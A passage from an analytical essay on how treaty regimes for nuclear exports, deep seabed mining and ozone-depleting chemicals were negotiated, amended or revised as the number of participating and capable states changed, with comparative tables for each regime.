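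The Nuclear Suppliers Group developed outside the treaty. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. India had never joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. The next year, seven exporters (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London to agree on common conditions of sale. Because the group was separate from the treaty, France could take part without having joined the treaty. The AI Safety Fundamentals collection explains that without common conditions, buyers could shop around for the weakest ones.

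For the same reason, the group had to admit new suppliers as they appeared. It now has 48 members and decides by consensus, so each new member adds a veto. But agreement has not become steadily harder as the group has grown. The original members could not agree to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. The group, by then 27 members, agreed to this rule in 1992, soon after the discovery in Iraq.

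The consensus rule then produced different results in two decisions about India. In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, 45 members agreed to exempt India from the 1992 condition, although Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had been reluctant. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China and some others insisted that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the group has not admitted India. Pakistan has also applied, and if India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's admission. The number of members changed little between the two decisions, so the important difference was probably that a major power objected in 2016.

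Firms created another gap. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment equipment to Libya and other countries, and a company in Malaysia, which was outside the suppliers' group, made some of the parts. In April 2004 the Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to control such exports and keep nuclear weapons from private groups. The Council's fifteen members made this rule for all UN members without a treaty that governments had to ratify.

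### Three attempts at amendment

States have also tried to amend treaties around the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with very different results.

| Proposed change | Consent needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the 1963 partial test ban to underground tests | A majority of parties, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | Conference in January 1991, no amendment |
| Enlarge the IAEA board from 35 to 43 | Two-thirds of IAEA members, plus an agreed list of regions | Adopted in 1999, not in force |
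| Strengthen the convention on physical protection | Two-thirds of parties | Adopted in 2005, in force in 2016 |

The test-ban conference shows that a large majority can do little against a veto held by named states. Six states proposed the amendment in 1988, and more than a third of the parties supported a conference, enough to force one. It met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991 and ended with a vote of 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to let its president continue consultations. The United States and Britain, which each held a veto, voted against.

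States later negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva committee, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, including India, and is still not in force. Abandoning the amendment therefore raised the number of states with a veto from three to 44. Even without a binding treaty, only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998.

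Amendments to the IAEA's statute need acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces four amendments concerning the agency's board. The first three, adopted in 1961, 1970 and 1984, took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1990 respectively. The fourth, adopted on 1 October 1999, had still not taken effect in September 2026. By 2025 it had 68 acceptances and needed 120, up from 96 in 2007 because more states had joined the agency. At that pace it will never take effect, since acceptances rose by one a year between 2017 and 2025, while the number required rose by slightly more than one a year on average from 2007 to 2025.

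The waits lengthened as membership grew, as the theory predicts. But the 1999 amendment is also harder to bring into force, because the board and the General Conference, in which all members sit, must each first approve a list assigning every member to a region. Each approval needs 90 per cent of the votes cast. Arab states did not want Israel in the Middle East group before a regional peace, and Mayhew found governments unwilling to discuss even a draft of the list. Some members now consider the amendment out of date. Twelve members still belong to no regional group, so they cannot be elected to the board, and Mayhew notes that most of them have not accepted the amendment that would place them in one.

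The third amendment, to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, succeeded. The convention, in force since 1987, had mainly covered the protection of material during international transport. In July 2005 its parties agreed to extend it to material stored or used domestically and to nuclear plants. The amendment took effect almost eleven years later, on 8 May 2016, after 102 of the 152 parties had accepted it. About 75 acceptances would have been enough if the number of parties had stayed at its 2005 level of roughly 110. The United States ratified only in 2015. Nobody seriously opposed the change, so the delay came mostly from slow domestic procedures and the rising number of acceptances required. Nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016 helped by pressing leaders to ratify.

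### A treaty that never started and a conference that failed

A treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, would meet part of India's demand from the 1960s. The General Assembly called for one in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament agreed on terms for negotiating it in 1995. The conference has 65 members and works by consensus. Its members have negotiated on the treaty only for a few weeks in 1998. In 2009 they adopted a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan then prevented them from carrying out the programme. Pakistan argues that a halt to new production would leave India with a permanently larger stock of material.

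Pakistan would have the same objection if all the non-nuclear members left, so the conference's growth from the 18 seats it had when it drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably not the main obstacle. Pakistan is one of only nine nuclear-armed states, and a treaty without it would do little to slow competition in South Asia. The consensus rule does prevent the other members from starting talks without Pakistan, as they did with the test ban.

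The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences also need consensus to agree on an outcome. Diplomats from 130 states attended the eleventh, held in New York over four weeks in April and May 2026. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on the eight-page draft and that he would not put it forward. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

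This was the third failure in a row. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and in 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. That diagnosis may be too narrow, since Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found divisions across disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses six months after the conference.

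The number of parties explains little about whether a review conference succeeds. The 2000 and 2010 conferences agreed on final documents with about as many parties as in 2026, while the 1980 conference failed with far fewer. In each of the last three failures, a nuclear-armed state was at the centre of the dispute. A failed conference does not change the parties' legal duties, although Do called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

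### The counts in 1968 and 2026

The count of five nuclear-armed states in 1968 excludes Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons but probably had its first by then. The four companies (Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano, the British, Dutch and German firm Urenco, and China's CNNC) supply nearly all the enriched uranium on the world market. Governments own all or most of each, so counting them separately adds few independent actors. The count of 191 treaty parties includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

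| | 1968 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 5 | 9 |
| Countries with nuclear power reactors | About a dozen | 32 (in 2024) |
| Companies selling enriched uranium on a large scale | None, only governments | 4 |
| Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 0 (62 signed on the first day) | 191 |
| Seats on the IAEA board | 25 | 35 |
| Members of the suppliers' group | None (7 in 1975) | 48 |
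| Members of the Geneva negotiating body | 18 | 65 |
| Time taken to agree on a major text | About 3 years, from first drafts to signature | No text after 33 years, for the fissile material treaty |
| Amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | None |

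## The seabed: a treaty rejected by leading mining states, then revised

The states that could reach orbit or build a bomb wrote most of the treaties on space and nuclear weapons, but in the deep seabed talks, the states that could hope to mine were heavily outnumbered. About 150 governments negotiated over minerals that only a handful of industrial groups could plan to collect. In 1982 they adopted a treaty that the United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and in 1994 they rewrote its mining rules without using its amendment clause.

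The minerals were manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie on the ocean floor several kilometres down and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A British expedition found them in the 1870s, but mining them looked feasible only in the 1960s. Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne (2002), in *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, trace the excitement to a 1965 book by John Mero, whose estimates of the quantities involved led many people to expect profitable mining soon. (All three writers took part in building the regime they describe.)

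Most nodules lie beyond any state's waters, where the traditional rule was freedom of the seas. Any company could collect them but had no right to stop a rival from working the same site. A report to a White House conference in 1965 concluded that miners would need exclusive rights to large areas, and that only international law could grant those rights. So even the most capable states wanted some kind of regime.

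On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed a treaty that would make the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and regulate it internationally, so that technologically advanced countries could not monopolise it. President Nixon endorsed the phrase "common heritage" in May 1970, and that December the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on the lines Pardo had proposed, by 108 votes to 0 with 14 abstentions. Under the declaration, no state could claim any part of the area, and a future treaty would govern mining and share the benefits fairly. Agreement came fairly easily at this stage, probably because the declaration did not settle who would do the mining.

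The UN committee on the seabed grew from 36 members in 1967 to 90 by the end of 1971. The General Assembly then decided to negotiate all the main questions of ocean law together, from fishing to naval passage through straits, at a conference that opened in 1973. In all, 160 states took part. Treves notes in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that the number of independent states had doubled in the decade before Pardo's speech, and that most of the new ones distrusted the existing rules.

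### Eight groups that could plan to mine

The conference drew up a list of capable actors in a resolution adopted with the treaty. The resolution gave special rights to "pioneer investors" that had already spent at least $30 million on seabed mining. It named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, and described four private consortia with members from Belgium, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, for a total of eight groups from eleven states. Developing countries could qualify later. One of the consortia had lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules in a 1978 trial. Because nobody had mined commercially, and nobody has since, a capable actor here is one that could make a serious plan to mine.

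States divided much as Rabitz's theory of states with and without a technology would predict. Some industrial states wanted an authority that did little more than issue licences to companies, with voting rules that gave them an effective veto. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted an international body to do all the mining and to decide by one vote per state. But technology did not fully determine states' interests. Canada and Australia, though industrial, exported the same metals from mines on land, so they had reason to fear competition from the seabed.

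In April 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered a compromise. Each company would propose two mining sites, and the international authority would choose one to mine itself or pass to developing countries. The company would mine the other. This "parallel system" became the basis of the final text, but argument over its terms continued. The committee on seabed mining held 56 formal meetings between 1974 and 1982, and many more informal ones.

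### What Part XI required

The result was Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the International Seabed Authority. Every party to the Convention belongs to the Authority and sits in its Assembly, and 36 members sit in its Council, which approves contracts. The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise, to work the sites that contractors gave up.

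The Enterprise had neither money nor equipment. The parties therefore had to finance its first mine through loans or loan guarantees, and contractors had to sell it their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Contractors owed a similar duty to developing countries. Part XI also protected mines on land by limiting seabed output for up to 25 years. The limit depended on growth in world nickel demand, and once mining was under way, new production could meet only about 60 per cent of that growth.

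Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If it failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments that would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified. Reagan's objection on amendments was to this kind of clause.

The conference had tried to decide everything by consensus, but Reagan's new demands made that impossible. On 30 April 1982 it adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it mainly because of the mining rules, Turkey and Venezuela because of rules that affected their sea boundaries, and Israel because of a role for the Palestine Liberation Organization. The abstainers included Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and the Soviet Union and its allies, which complained that the pioneer rules favoured Western consortia. France and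 Japan voted in favour.

Most of the abstainers had signed by the deadline in December 1984, but Britain and West Germany had not. Signing committed a state to little, as with the Moon Agreement, and the industrial states that signed put off ratifying. The Convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force, and almost all of the first 60 came from developing countries.

### The miners' own arrangement

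The capable states had meanwhile begun to make their own rules. In 1980 the US Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let the government license American companies to explore and mine beyond national waters until a treaty took effect for the United States. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy passed similar laws. In September 1982 Britain, France, the United States and West Germany agreed on a way to settle overlapping claims. In August 1984 eight states (those four plus Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands) promised not to license sites that another of the eight had already licensed. That year the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued exploration licences to the four consortia.

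A small club therefore agreed within about two years, which supports the idea that fewer actors reach agreement more easily. But its agreement was much less ambitious, because it mainly prevented members from licensing the same site twice and could not bind anyone else. In 1985 the commission preparing the Authority's work declared claims made outside the Convention illegal, so a bank lending to a licensed company had to consider whether other states would respect the company's title.

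None of the licensed companies went on to mine. Low metal prices could explain this even without the legal dispute, so we can't tell whether the club's rules would have been enough in a better market.

### How states changed Part XI without amending it

By 1990 there was much less to dispute, because metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked unlikely before the next century. The Cold War was ending, and many governments that had favoured state planning were turning towards markets. Developing countries also faced having to fund the Authority and the Enterprise without the richest states. In July 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invited governments to informal talks on the parts of the treaty that kept industrial states from joining.

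The talks took fifteen meetings over four years, according to the United Nations overview *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. Participants first identified nine problem areas, including costs, voting, technology transfer and production limits. From 1992 the meetings were open to all states, and 75 to 90 delegations attended. In August 1993 a few delegates from developed and developing countries circulated a full draft, known as the "boat paper", that did not commit their governments. Nandan, who represented Fiji, chaired this group. Its draft became the basis for the final text, much as Kahler recommended for large conferences.

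Negotiators could not use the Convention's own amendment procedure because the Convention was not yet in force and the bodies that would have to approve an amendment to Part XI did not exist. Even after entry into force, the Council and Assembly would have had to approve an amendment and three-quarters of the parties would have had to ratify it, and the states that wanted the changes would have had no vote because they were not parties. Negotiators considered a protocol of amendment, an agreed interpretation, a temporary arrangement and an additional agreement. They concluded that the solution had to be legally binding, avoid leaving two rival sets of rules, and respect the position of states that had already ratified.

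In November 1993 the Convention received its sixtieth ratification, so it was due to enter into force a year later with Part XI unchanged. That deadline sped up the talks, which produced a separate treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). Under its terms, the two texts count as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever they conflict.

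The agreement collected consent in three ways:

- A state that joined the Convention after 28 July 1994 automatically accepted the agreement too.
- A state that had already ratified the Convention could sign the agreement under a simplified procedure, and was then bound after twelve months unless it objected in writing.
- If the agreement was not in force by 16 November 1994, when the Convention took effect, every state that had supported its adoption would apply it provisionally unless it gave notice that it would not.

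Silence therefore counted as consent at several points, as it does under the tacit procedure for ship safety. The negotiators also protected the capable states by requiring that at least seven of the 40 ratifications needed come from states on the 1982 list of pioneers, including five developed ones. If too few pioneers had joined by November 1998, provisional application would have ended. No single state had a veto, but the likely miners together could have stopped the agreement.

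Under this method, a state that ratified the Convention before July 1994 and never signed the agreement is not legally bound by the agreement. A United Nations treaty record lists 151 parties to the agreement in 2024, compared with about 170 for the Convention. In practice, the Convention parties that have not joined the agreement take part in the Authority under the new rules.

### What the agreement dropped and who gained a veto

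The agreement kept the common-heritage principle and the Authority but removed most of what the industrial states had objected to. It dropped the production ceiling, the duty to sell technology, and the review conference, which had the power to impose amendments on a minority. Parties no longer had to finance the Enterprise, and the Authority's staff would carry out its functions until it could join a commercially sound joint venture.

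The new voting rules gave each of four groups of states, called "chambers", a veto in the Council. The Council first seeks consensus. If that fails, it can decide most matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, unless a majority in any chamber opposes the decision.

| Chamber | Seats | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Major consumers or importers of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
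| Major exporters of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states | Varies | A majority |

Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. This arrangement resembles the weighted votes of the International Monetary Fund, but it is based on investment and trade rather than money contributed. The consumers' chamber also reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy in November 1994, which was the United States, although the text does not name it.

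Miners' applications are even easier to approve. If the Authority's expert commission recommends one, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members vote to reject it, including a majority in every chamber. When all four members of a chamber vote, two of them can block a rejection. If the Council does not act within 60 days, approval is normally automatic.

On 28 July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to 0. Seven states abstained, including Russia, whose proposals the negotiators had not accepted. Another 56 did not vote. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States were among the sponsors. Germany joined the Convention that October, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996.

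The revision took four years, against fifteen from Pardo's speech to the signing of the Convention, although more states existed by the time of the revision and more of them had invested in exploration. Larger numbers therefore do not always make change harder. The comparison somewhat overstates how quick the revision was, because the conference of 1973 to 1982 had to settle all of ocean law and the later talks concerned only one part of it. Still, the main reason for the difference seems to be that mining had become a distant prospect, so governments could give up claims to profits that nobody expected for decades. The states that had fought for Part XI also had a poor alternative, which was to keep a text that the likely miners would ignore.

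### Why the United States stayed out

President Clinton's administration signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the Convention in October 1994. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block approval, which requires two-thirds of the senators present.

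The remaining objections have little to do with the terms that Reagan rejected. Opponents do not want to pay an international body a share of revenue from oil and gas on the outer continental shelf, and they fear lawsuits in international tribunals. They also argue that the United States already enjoys the Convention's navigation rights as customary law. Supporters reply that American companies cannot get a secure title to a mining site unless the United States joins. American demands shaped the 1994 revision more than any other state's, but the United States remained outside because a third of the Senate was unwilling to join.

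### A mining code that any Council member can block

The Authority has adopted regulations for exploration, but not for commercial mining. The missing rules, known as the mining code, would cover matters including environmental standards, inspection and royalties. Twenty-one contractors hold 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

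The Convention requires the Council to adopt the mining code by consensus, not by chamber voting, and the 1994 agreement kept that requirement. Any of the 36 members can therefore block the code, while two members of a small chamber may be enough to secure approval of a particular application.

The industrial states wanted to ensure that opponents could not block mining by refusing to agree on regulations. Under the agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application on the basis of the Convention and whatever rules exist.

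Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, was the first state to use the clause. It did so in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Governments disagree about whether "consider and provisionally approve" requires approval, and the Council has said that commercial mining should not begin without rules. Nobody has tested the question, because The Metals Company turned to the United States before submitting the application it had planned for June 2025.

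Meanwhile, opposition to mining grew. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the industry, says more than 40 governments now support a moratorium or have taken similar positions. They include Britain, which sponsors exploration contracts. France and Germany also sponsor contracts, but France has called for a ban and Germany for a precautionary pause. Nauru, which has no mining technology of its own, wants to go ahead. The division between states with and without the technology therefore explains much less than it did in the 1970s. The current dispute is largely about environmental damage, which the negotiators of the early 1990s had taken off their list because they no longer considered it controversial.

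The Council met again from 13 to 24 July 2026, and the Authority's annual session ended without an agreed code, as dpa-AFX reported in *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council also extended a disputed exploration contract. In *Kingston's Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean*, Michel (2026), a former president of Seychelles, regretted that governments had not chosen a pause. The session left opponents without the moratorium they wanted and companies without rules under which to mine.

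The Authority also faces its first contested case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law-of-the-sea tribunal in Hamburg. NORI and a sister company, TOML, brought the case. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls it the first judicial test of the limits on the Authority's discretion.

### Licences under American law

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 act, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. On 30 September 2026 conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying the company's exploration application, a step before granting a licence. They argue the agency had not released the documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges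 Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

In early November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant. The areas claimed under American law are now comparable in size to those the Authority has licensed, according to Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The exploration leases the administration awarded in November 2026 are separate from these claims because they cover 31.5 million acres of federal waters, which the Authority does not govern (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever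 Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

The United States is not a party, so the Convention does not bind it directly, though many governments regard the ban on claiming the seabed as customary law. It is also more isolated than in 1984, because the other seven states in the 1984 arrangement have all joined the Convention, which forbids its parties to recognise mining rights acquired outside the system. A company with an American permit could lift nodules, but it might struggle to find a country willing to process them or a ship registered in a state that accepts its title. If the metal found a large enough market, one capable state could undermine rules that about 170 parties have accepted. The American market might be large enough, so the outcome of these applications matters more to the regime than another year without a code.

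### The figures in 1982 and 2026

Several of the 21 contractors have sponsoring states, such as Nauru, that provide little more than a legal home. The total excludes firms that have applied only under American law.

| | 1982 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able to plan seabed mining | 8 | 21 contractors |
| States behind them | 11 | About 20 |
| Companies mining commercially | 0 | 0 |
| States negotiating the rules | 160 | About 170 in the Authority, 36 of them on its Council |
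| Parties to the Convention | 0 (just opened for signature) | About 170 |
| Time taken to agree on a major text | 15 years, from Pardo's speech to signature | 4 years for the 1994 agreement; no mining code 5 years after Nauru's request |
| Formal amendments to Part XI | None | None, but one implementing agreement |

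## The ozone layer: few producers and limits tightened without ratification

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have amended it five times and tightened its limits at several other meetings, while their number grew from about 60 in 1990 to 198. The Protocol is therefore the best evidence that a technology regime with many members can still change its rules. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of capable actors, because the number of states that make the chemicals was never large and has probably fallen.

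The first of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, non-flammable substances used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole.

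### DuPont and the other producers

In 1986, companies that reported to the American chemical industry's association made 749,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs. Plants in the European Community made half of that and American plants nearly a third, according to McDonald (1989) in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*. The total excludes the Soviet Union and China, and tables for 1981 that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated list four Indian and Argentine companies separately. About twenty states made CFCs, most in small amounts.

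The American firm DuPont made 20 to 25 per cent of the world's CFCs, according to the Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #3* (1986). Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) counts fewer than half a dozen major producers and explains why DuPont came to want limits on its own product. American consumers turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and the government banned most of them in 1978, which left producers with too many plants and poor profits. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but it stopped funding the research when further regulation began to look unlikely, because customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs remained on sale.

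The ozone hole revived the threat of regulation, and in September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. It expected CFC substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Making the substitutes also required plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which few rivals could afford to build. A refrigerator contains so little CFC that switching to a substitute would hardly change its price. An international limit would therefore create a market for the substitutes that DuPont could not create by itself.

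Diplomats instead credited a new environmental awareness, and companies said they had followed the science. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. One of its managers testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because DuPont had already made its main commercial decision in 1986, but they conclude that science, politics and profit were all necessary.

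DuPont had possible substitutes for years but did little with them until the ozone hole made regulation likely. Commercial interest therefore better explains why DuPont, the largest producer, stopped resisting than why governments acted. It also doesn't explain why European producers, which had similar long-term interests, resisted for longer. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

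Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* makes a stronger case for corporate influence on the later revisions. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on companies to tell them how soon a ban was feasible. In 1990 the European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, and Germany's Hoechst was ready for an early date. The United States and Japan preferred 2000, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible. The parties settled on 2000.

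But the producers did not control which alternatives their customers chose. European spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons instead of the producers' substitutes. Electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them altogether, and world use of the CFC used for this cleaning fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

Olson's argument about group size implies that having few producers both helped and hindered regulation. Governments had few firms to regulate, but those firms could organise more easily against regulation, as they had done for a decade. Their united opposition ended when the largest producer saw that it could profit by breaking with the others.

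### The 1987 treaty and the countries outside it

Talks began in 1981 and led to the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), which commits states to cooperate on research but does not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. In September 1987 representatives of 46 nations adopted the Montreal Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Industrial countries had to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them by 20 per cent from 1993 and by half from 1998. They also had to freeze three halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals, from 1992.

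The Protocol could enter into force only once at least 11 states had ratified it, and those states had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The first condition was easy to meet, but the second meant the treaty could not start without most of the large users. The European Community's members consumed about 259,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs, equal to 35 per cent of the reporting companies' output. World output was somewhat higher, so the Community alone was just short of the one-third share needed to block the treaty. Both conditions were met in time for the Protocol to enter into force on 1 January 1989.

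Industrial countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs, but demand was growing fast in poorer countries, and India and China could make their own. If those two stayed out of the agreement and expanded production, they could undo much of what the others achieved. In the participation game, an outsider gets the full benefit of others' restraint, and the negotiators made staying out less attractive in several ways.

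The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-parties. A country that complied with the limits without joining was exempt. Each new member closed another market to non-parties, so the cost of staying out rose as membership grew.

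They also let a developing country delay each cut by ten years, as long as its use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

India and China still did not join, and McDonald reported in 1989 that they seemed to be waiting for definite offers of help. In London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching. They set it at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, which negotiators understood to mean mainly China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

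The sequence suggests that money mattered more than trade, since both countries had held out when they faced only the trade rules. But those rules were just beginning to take effect, so we can't fully separate the two influences. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the parties rejected any compulsory licensing of technology, which protected DuPont and its rivals. The seabed negotiators had required such transfers in 1982, and the United States stayed out partly for that reason. The industrial states were more willing to pay for new equipment than to force their firms to sell it.

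The fund also helped create producers. C2ES (2015), an American climate-policy organisation, notes that part of one payment to China went to a new plant making HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs. A few transnational companies held the first patents on such substitutes, but firms in developing countries later patented their own processes.

### How an adjustment differs from an amendment

The parties can change the Protocol in two ways, and they usually did both at the same meeting.

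| Step | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits and dates for chemicals already listed | Anything, including the list of chemicals |
| Notice of the proposal | Six months | Six months |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds, including a majority of developing and a majority of industrial parties voting | Two-thirds of the parties voting |
| Ratification | None | 20 parties in each case so far |
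| Whom it binds | Every party | Parties that ratify |

An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN depositary notifies the parties. A party cannot opt out by objecting, as it could under tacit acceptance. To avoid an adjustment, a government would have to leave the Protocol, which requires a year's notice. No government has done so.

At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day. The adjustment entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, but the amendment did not enter into force until 10 August 1992. Only the amendment needed the Community's approval (Council of the European Communities, *91/690/EEC*, 1991).

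The most important cuts came by adjustment. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of the five CFCs by 1998. The London adjustment changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in Copenhagen in 1992 moved the date to 1996. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes agreed at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. In September 2007, for example, when the protocol had 191 parties, they agreed to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs. That change took effect eight months later, in May 2008. The London adjustment had also taken eight months, with less than a third as many parties.

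The voting rule for adjustments has changed once. In 1987 a proposal needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States and the European Community could together have blocked any proposal. The London amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing and industrial parties. This gave developing countries a joint veto, although they used little of the chemicals at the time.

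The rule now does more to protect the industrial countries. If all 198 parties voted, 67 would have to vote no to defeat a proposal on the two-thirds test, but about 25 of the roughly 50 industrial parties could defeat it by denying it a majority in their group. China now makes most of the chemicals still in wide use, but neither it nor the United States can veto a proposal alone.

The parties have never used the rule, because they have always reached consensus. In July 2026 they needed an extraordinary meeting to fill seats on the committee that reviews compliance. A vote there would have been the first in the Protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), but they avoided one. A holdout that knows it can be outvoted may settle sooner, but the record doesn't prove that this happened.

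### Five amendments and the threshold of 20

The London amendment extended controls to more CFCs and two solvents, and set up the fund. The Copenhagen amendment added HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide, and the Montreal amendment introduced licences for imports and exports. The Beijing amendment added another chemical and further limits on HCFCs. The Kigali amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The party counts before 2016 are approximate.

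| Amendment | Adopted | In force | Months between | Months to 20 ratifications | Parties to the Protocol, at adoption and at entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 | 22 | 60, 80 |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | 19 | 16 | 90, 135 |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 10 November 1999 | 26 | 23 | 160, 170 |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 25 February 2002 | 27 | 24 | 170, 180 |
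| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 27 | 13 | 197, 197 |

The delay before each amendment took effect stayed near two years while membership more than tripled, mostly because the drafters required only 20 ratifications each time. Twenty was a third of the parties in 1990 and a tenth in 2016, so the condition became easier to meet as membership grew. The constant delay therefore doesn't show that the number of parties is irrelevant.

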